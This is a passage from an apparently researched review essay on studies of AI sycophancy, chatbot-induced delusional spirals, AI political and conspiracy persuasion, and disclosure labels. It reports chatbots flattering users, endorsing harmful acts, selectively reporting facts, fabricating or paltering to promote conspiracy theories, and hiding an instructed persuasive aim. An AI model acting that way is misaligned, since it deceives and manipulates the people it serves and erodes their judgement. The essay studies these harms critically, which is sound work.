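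Those questions have answers that someone can look up, but most requests for advice do not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

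When the models clearly approved or disapproved of a harmful, deceptive or illegal action, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they also endorsed it 47% of the time. For the typical model, about 1,400 of 6,560 replies were that clear, so the share of all replies that endorsed something harmful was closer to a tenth. The models tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which companies have since replaced, and current products may do better or worse.

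### How agreeable evidence misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths show that a flattering chatbot can mislead a user even without vanity or wishful thinking on her part, if she misunderstands how it picks its evidence.

Their example comes from a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule that produced them. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to "even numbers rising by 2" and 0.4 to "any even numbers", which happens to be the true rule. She tells a chatbot that she favours the first and asks for another example, and it offers 8-10-12. Under the narrow rule, every example would look like this. Under the broad rule, let us say that a quarter of them would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the narrow rule a new probability of

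(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86

A second agreeable example raises her confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25²) = 0.96. She is now nearly certain of a false rule, even though her arithmetic is correct.

She wrongly assumed that the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule. If it always picks examples that fit the rule she stated, she will see a fitting example whichever rule is true. Seeing one then has probability 1 under both rules, so she should have stayed at 0.6.

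Batista and Griffiths also prove that, in their model, the average belief across many such users does not change. People state each rule as often as they believe it, so 60% of users in this example name the narrow rule and 40% name the broad one. The chatbot draws an example from whichever rule it hears. Everyone who named the narrow rule sees an example that fits it. So do a quarter of the others, while the rest see something like 2-8-14, which eliminates the narrow rule. Belief in the narrow rule is then 0.86 for 70% of users and zero for the other 30%, so the average is 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.6, the same as at the start.

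This holds for any set of rules. Write h for a rule, d₀ for the numbers seen at the start, d for the new example, and Z(d) for the overall probability of that example, which is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) over all the rules. Bayes' rule divides by Z(d). But Z(d) is also how often users as a group will see that example, since the chatbot draws it from the rules they name. In the average the two cancel:

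Σ_d Z(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) / Z(d)] = p(h | d₀)

A chatbot that ignored what users said and drew from the true rule would have quite a different effect.

| Examples seen | Belief of users who still hold the false rule | Share who still hold it, agreeable chatbot | Average belief, agreeable chatbot | Share who still hold it, independent chatbot | Average belief, independent chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
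| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.60 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 63% | 0.60 | 6% | 0.06 |

If the agreeable conversations went on long enough, 60% of users would become certain of the false rule and 40% of the true one. The population would keep its mix of opinions, so measuring diversity would not reveal the problem, which is that people would be more certain than the evidence justified.

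Average belief in the false rule stays the same only because the theorem assumes that people name each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If every user instead named the rule she thought more likely, all of them would see a fitting example, and the average would rise to 0.86.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play the game with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Each person saw 2-4-6, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Twice more, the chatbot supplied a new sequence and the person answered again. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

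| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the user's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the user's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Another group used a chatbot that had instructions to validate their thinking enthusiastically but no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

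The best evidence in the experiment is the large gap between random examples and the default chatbot, although this comparison was exploratory. The planned comparisons were less clear. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would find the rule more often with contradicting examples than with fitting ones. They did, by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). People found the rule less often with the default chatbot than with contradicting examples, but this difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

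The paper also concludes that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to one told to confirm. But the test treated the two as equivalent if the shares of people who found the rule differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. Both groups' success rates were below that, so the test was almost certain to find them equivalent. The safer conclusion is that the default chatbot made people somewhat more confident and rarely helped them find the rule.

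Random examples may have worked better than contradicting ones because they rule out more hypotheses. If a player thinks the numbers rise by 2, then 2-8-14 refutes that idea, but she can fall back on "even numbers rising in equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both. An adviser who always takes the opposite side still chooses evidence based on what the user believes.

In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples, so the people who stayed may have been more patient or better at puzzles. This cannot explain the main result, because about 24% of the random group would still have found the rule even if a fifth of the group had left and all of those people would have failed. The fall in confidence would also still be about 48 points if the confidence of everyone who left had not changed. The dropout also suggests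 that people don't enjoy having their guesses contradicted, which matters to a company that wants them to return.

The game took most people five or six minutes, and nobody cared about the answer beforehand. Its structure also makes the effect more likely. The obvious guess is narrower than the true rule, so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, and looking for confirmation can never expose the mistake. When someone's belief conflicts with the truth instead of being too narrow, a system that sticks to facts will sometimes have nothing to offer that supports the belief.

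### Delusional spirals

Some people have come to believe outlandish things after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people harmed in this way, has documented almost 300 cases. Journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

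Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could do this to a perfectly rational person. An imaginary user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. In each round she voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her belief. The chatbot then receives two facts about vaccines, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. In some rounds it reports one of them at random. In the others it says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. She trusts the chatbot and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A catastrophic spiral means she becomes at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous within 100 rounds.

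Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% when she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. With an impartial chatbot, her chance of reaching 99% is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. With a chatbot that always flatters, she reached it in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% misled her detectably more often than an impartial chatbot did. Random falsehoods misled her less often than flattering ones because they did not depend on what she had said, and so did not feed her beliefs back to her.

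Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false, which is the aim of retrieval and citation, reduced the spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. Suppose it always flatters but has to choose between its two facts, each with a 40% chance of suggesting that vaccines are dangerous. When she says they are dangerous, it can support her if either fact suggests danger, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, she hears a fact suggesting danger only if both do, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she hears facts suggesting danger 40% of the time on average, which matches their true proportion. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, most of what she hears will support it, moving her further from the truth even though every statement is true.

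The other remedy is to tell her that chatbots flatter. In this version she knows exactly how the chatbot works except for how often it flatters, which she estimates during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted it. When Chandra and colleagues combined both remedies, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 20% and above. The chatbot that kept to the facts was more dangerous to this wary user than the one that lied, probably because flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

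The remedies can still limit spiralling. A user who understands the chatbot's method and reasons perfectly is well calibrated, so she will rarely become 99% sure of something false. Her chance of such a spiral is at most about 1%, averaged over the rates of flattery she initially thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases are sometimes small, but they worry about scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users may do worse than this ideal one. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. The model doesn't establish whether a warning label can make ordinary people as wary as its informed user.

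Several of the model's other assumptions matter too:

- The user has no other source of information. One conversation with a doctor would bring in facts that nobody had selected to please her. People in real spirals often withdraw from others, however, which makes the assumption more realistic for them than for most users.
- The chatbot has only two facts to choose from. With ten, at least one would point towards danger 99% of the time, so a ban on falsehoods would protect her much less than it does in the simulation.
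- Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a realistic rate of sycophancy, based on the study by Fanous and colleagues. But that study counted many replies as sycophantic that did not replace a right answer with a wrong one.
- They describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is true of her logic, but stubborn people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and someone who barely moves with each message may never reach 99%.

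So the model shows that a spiral does not require a foolish or unwell user. It cannot say how many people will have one.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had been harmed, by their own account or their family's. The researchers had another language model label the messages, and it flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one count and more than 80% by another. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their remark was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

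These logs show that flattery is pervasive in such conversations, but not that it caused the delusions. The researchers had no logs from ordinary users to compare, and if the chatbot flatters everyone, flattery would not explain why these 19 people developed delusions when most users do not. Declarations of love may prolong conversations, but long conversations could just as easily lead to declarations of love. The count of sycophantic messages also includes summaries of what the user has just said, which a good listener would offer too. The labelling model's labels matched those of the human majority 78% of the time. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but the smaller number with its successor, GPT-5, also contained sycophancy and delusions.

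### What agreement does to everyone else

Most users are not at risk of delusions, so effects on ordinary judgement probably matter more in total. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot took some participants' side about as often as commercial systems do, and it disapproved of what the rest had done. Afterwards, the first group was about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among people who read a single reply about an imagined dispute. In participants' letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

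The comparison was between approval and disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them for approval. A chatbot that declines to judge may therefore reassure someone who ought to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

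However, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision and found that, on average, it moved them away from their initial leanings. This happened even though the model was measurably sycophantic, in that it flattered users and offered more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite effect.

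Perhaps this is because people already know the arguments for their own side. If a chatbot gives five reasons in favour and two against, only the two against may be new to the user. In the Bayesian models, by contrast, when the chatbot flatters, it says nothing against the user's opinion if it can avoid it. A moderately sycophantic adviser may therefore be better than no adviser, even if it is worse than an impartial one. This result is harder to reconcile with the political experiments, where agreeable conversations did harden people's views. People may hold those views more firmly than a leaning in a decision task, and the chatbots in those experiments may have been more one-sided.

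The evidence on preferences is more consistent. Cheng's participants rated agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair when it had only echoed them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased. They saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so the people most in need of correction may be the quickest to dismiss it. Sycophancy may also affect how people experience talking to each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, in which the effect described in the title developed over time.

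### Changing the model

The remedy best supported by experiments with human participants is to choose evidence without regard to what the user believes. In the number game, random sequences did this, and five times as many people found the rule as with the default chatbot. A chatbot that uses retrieval could do something similar by broadening the user's queries. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study of internet search by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often type queries such as "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give a fairer picture, and do not notice the slant. Leung and Urminsky also found that broader searches made people more willing to revise their beliefs. A chatbot could also draft its answer before it sees the user's opinion.

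Giving people unbiased evidence is harder in practice than in the number game. The researchers could draw examples from the true rule because they had invented it, but a chatbot asked about vaccines can draw only on the documents it finds. A neutral search removes the user's slant but keeps any slant in the sources. It also doesn't suit every task, since someone who asks for help with a wedding speech wants help with her own ideas.

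Making chatbots less warm is another possibility. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five language models on about 3,700 replies that GPT-4o had been instructed to rewrite in a friendlier style while keeping the content the same. The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

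| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the researchers' example, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees with him.

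After the extra training, the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics held up, except for the smallest model's score on knowledge. The training therefore did not simply damage the models, and a developer who relied on such tests would have noticed nothing. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers suspect that warmth and frankness often conflict in the human writing these models learn from, so training for one somewhat reduces the other.

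Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer, but the study did not measure how the replies affected users' beliefs. Other experiments suggest that a colder tone alone would not protect users. Cheng and colleagues wrote approving and disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and humanlike, one neutral and machinelike. The style had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Boissin's team also found that tone made no detectable difference when GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories. The harm therefore seems to come from what a warm model says, and a kind reply that disagrees should work about as well as a cold one.

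In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts hardened people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, keep much of what users enjoy and still give them the facts on both sides.

Training a model to do this reliably is difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They have not tried either approach, and they leave open whether the model would stay both warm and accurate. Earlier work on sycophancy alone is a little more encouraging. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on simple synthetic data reduced sycophancy in models' answers, but we would learn more from an experiment that compared users' beliefs before and after such retraining. The experiment would also need to run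 for weeks, because people asked which version they prefer after one conversation are likely to choose the flattering one.

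## How strongly a system may persuade

Sycophantic chatbots push people further towards what they already think. Someone can also instruct a chatbot to persuade people of a new position, and recent experiments show that chatbots do this well even when the position is false. A designer might therefore want to limit how persuasive a system is. But chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, which is also what most people want from them.

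### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated it again. The persuasive effect, measured as the average difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation, was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

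| What the researchers varied | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | +2.3 points |
| Post-training for persuasion, companies' finished models | +0.6 points |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
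| Information about the user | +0.4 points |

Post-training increased the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions increased it by up to 27%. The successful kind of post-training used a reward model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion most. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

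Personalization, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and training it on data that included age, gender and party, but no method added more than a point. Every version of the chatbot could still respond to what the person wrote during the conversation, so this shows only that information collected beforehand adds little.

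The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had finished training. These figures are correlations, because the researchers did not set the number of claims directly.

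A search-enabled model checked 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points and produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

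The persuasion does not seem to come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run short of true ones. If so, a rule against false claims would not make someone with a good case much less persuasive.

### Matching the AI to human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

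| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It did not significantly improve their results. (The last row compares them only with the AI systems in the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

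The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore held some of the AI systems to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. These systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

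Designers could therefore limit message length and speed, which an outsider can measure without deciding whether the AI is right. But the experiment changed both together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Restricted and unrestricted systems had about the same number of exchanges, so the drop in claims came from shorter messages. A word limit without the delay might therefore have most of the same effect. The delay may also have mattered, though, by giving readers time to think of objections. An experiment that varied length and speed separately would show how much each contributes.

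A word limit would probably have to be severe to eliminate the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The researchers plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims. If that relation explains the whole effect of the restriction, each halving of claims lowers persuasion by about 4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points, so halving the usual length would still leave the AI ahead.

Such a limit would make the AI less useful. People who talked to the restricted AI rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Fifty words are enough to tell a pupil that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, but not to lay out the evidence on each side. A short answer can also be more misleading than a long one, because it has less room for qualifications and sources. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects needs the full list, and would reasonably object to waiting a minute and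 a half for each part of it. Giving short replies by default, and more detail when the user asks, would avoid much of this problem. The limit could also apply only to chatbots that campaigns deploy.

Limiting claims might also do less to restrain persuasion aimed at action. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), that earlier work found that information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action, and that effects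 on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated.

### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasive chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds, over about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. The researchers suggest that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs failed because they did not address each believer's own reasons.

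*Science* issued an expression of concern about this study because the researchers had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that, according to the researchers, a reanalysis upholds the findings. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which they corrected in September 2026, includes 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported, but the 20% reduction and its persistence both remain.

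Later experiments also support the finding, though several involve the same researchers. They include the studies by Boissin's and Ballot's teams, and *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found the effect in most of them. In *Artificial Influence*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o for up to five rounds, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. Labelling the model as an expert worked better than labelling it as a fellow survey-taker, whereas Boissin's team found no difference between an expert label and an AI label.

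Correction seems harder when an event has just happened and little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both times, belief fell about 7 points more among people who debated their theory with a chatbot than among people who discussed something unrelated with one, and about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts.

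In conversations after the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts and more on open questions and advice to wait for evidence, so the number of claims can't fully explain why these conversations work. But the effects were smaller than the 12 to 17 points first reported for established conspiracy theories, perhaps because the model had fewer facts to offer.

Evidence is mixed on whether such corrections protect people against the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had debated the chatbot were less likely to hold conspiratorial views about a second attempt on his life. The Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

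### Promoting false beliefs, and an accuracy instruction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as it can persuade them not to. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to lie in every experiment except the third. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, and also checked the persuading models' claims.

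| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 40.7% |
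| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82.1% |

On average, the chatbot was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it promoted a theory. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. They also found it more collaborative, presumably because it was agreeing with something they half believed. However, in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

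Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but did not significantly change its power to correct them. This is encouraging for designers because the instruction mainly reduced harmful persuasion, which a word limit probably would not do. However, the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one within a single randomised group.

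The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began to list accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory with only 64% of its previous effect, which still raised belief by nearly 8 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as in the earlier example of deaths reported after vaccination, and checking each claim separately will not catch it.

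The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A company can therefore build a product that resists such instructions. But some conspiracies are real, so the company has to decide which claims its product will refuse to defend.

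Immediate correction also worked well. In the first experiment, participants learned afterwards that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief ended about 6 points lower than it started. Outside an experiment, someone who has misled people has no reason to tell them so.

False beliefs may also spread less readily than corrections. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts. After a model argued against their theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory changed what people would share much less, even when they changed what people believed.

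### Persuasion outside paid experiments

These experiments may overstate how much chatbots influence people in ordinary life. Researchers paid the participants, and the political conversations in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most people don't want to discuss tax policy with a chatbot for that long. The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

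The effect on overall opinion depends heavily on how many people the system reaches. If a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one such conversation, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points at first, and by about 0.1 points several months later. A campaign that already struggles to get people to read a leaflet may not gain much from a chatbot.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics (Hackenburg et al., 2026), so no campaign has to attract them. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. People may return to the same subject many times, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. An effect that lasts for months is also unlikely to come only from participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted.

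The objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts that campaign chatbots will sway whole elections. It is a weaker argument against rules for popular assistants, because even a small effect per conversation could add up across many users. But the experiments tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade, and most everyday conversations involve no such instruction. Researchers could better estimate the effect of ordinary use by tracking people's beliefs over months, with different groups using different versions of the same assistant.

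### Four possible rules

One possible rule would forbid giving a chatbot a persuasive aim without telling its users. This would cover a campaign that presents its chatbot as a neutral guide to the candidates, or a shop whose assistant secretly favours certain products. An auditor could often find the aim by reading the chatbot's instructions, but finding it would be harder if a company had trained the preference into the model or used a reward model to select persuasive replies. The rule would also miss unintended slants, including most sycophancy. And disclosure may not weaken the persuasion. Researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, though disclosing the persuader's aim would give people more information than such a label does.

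Requiring accurate claims has better experimental support. It would prohibit invented evidence, and the experiments with GPT-4o suggest that honest correction would remain almost as effective. But it would still allow paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, and it would be less useful for political opinions. For example, whether a country should raise taxes on flights is not a matter of fact, so a chatbot could argue one side with carefully chosen facts without breaking the rule. A stricter rule could also require the overall impression to be accurate, but someone would then have to judge the conclusion as well as the facts, which is hardest on disputed questions.

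A limit on how much a chatbot may say would restrict some persuasion that the accuracy rule allows, since it applies to true and false claims alike. It would therefore also make a chatbot less persuasive when correcting a dangerous mistake. It would not prevent persuasion spread over many short conversations, and it would do little about a brief reply that tells users they are right. It makes most sense for chatbots that start political conversations with strangers, who have not asked for a full answer and lose little if they get a short one.

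The fourth rule would allow persuasion only when the user asks for it. It would forbid an assistant from answering a question about voting dates and then arguing for a candidate. It would also let people decide when to have their views challenged, as some already do. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026) reports that teachers have used the chatbot from the 2024 study in critical-thinking lessons. But few people with a false belief will ask a chatbot to talk them out of it, and the rule would allow an assistant to argue that the moon landings were fake if a user asked for the best case. The rule also needs a clear boundary between persuading and answering. If a user asks whether the moon landings happened, a truthful reply with evidence may change her mind, and any sensible rule would allow it.

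A general assistant could combine accuracy with persuasion on request by answering factual questions fully and truthfully, and arguing for one side only when the user wants that, still using accurate claims. A campaign's chatbot exists to persuade, so disclosure and a length limit would be more useful for it. None of these rules would stop someone who runs their own model and ignores them. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o is freely available, and its users can change its instructions and training.

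## Warnings and labels

A campaign or a shop could cheaply comply with a rule requiring it to disclose its chatbot's aim, because it wouldn't have to change the model. But the rule would protect people only if they used the information. In trials from 2026, a few sentences of warning roughly halved a chatbot's political influence, but similar notices did little to reduce the effect of flattery or sales talk.

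### How a warning is meant to work

Warnings rely on an idea from Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), that people resist a message when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who learns that an assistant earns a commission on one camera will give less weight to its praise of that camera. The warning works only if she notices it, learns something new from it, and connects that to what she is reading.

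The simplest disclosure label, a notice that the user is talking to an AI, does little to reduce the AI's influence because most people already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that they were talking to an AI, and then saw the same message in a banner throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it, and the analysis ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. In the labelled group, 97.8% remembered the label, but at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

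The third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, and the adjusted difference from the AI-label group was 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants in this group wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group and said they had looked harder for flaws in the arguments, but they were not significantly angrier.

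They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their aims voluntarily. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots were known to be persuasive, so the drop in points would probably be smaller on an average issue.

### A general warning about persuasion

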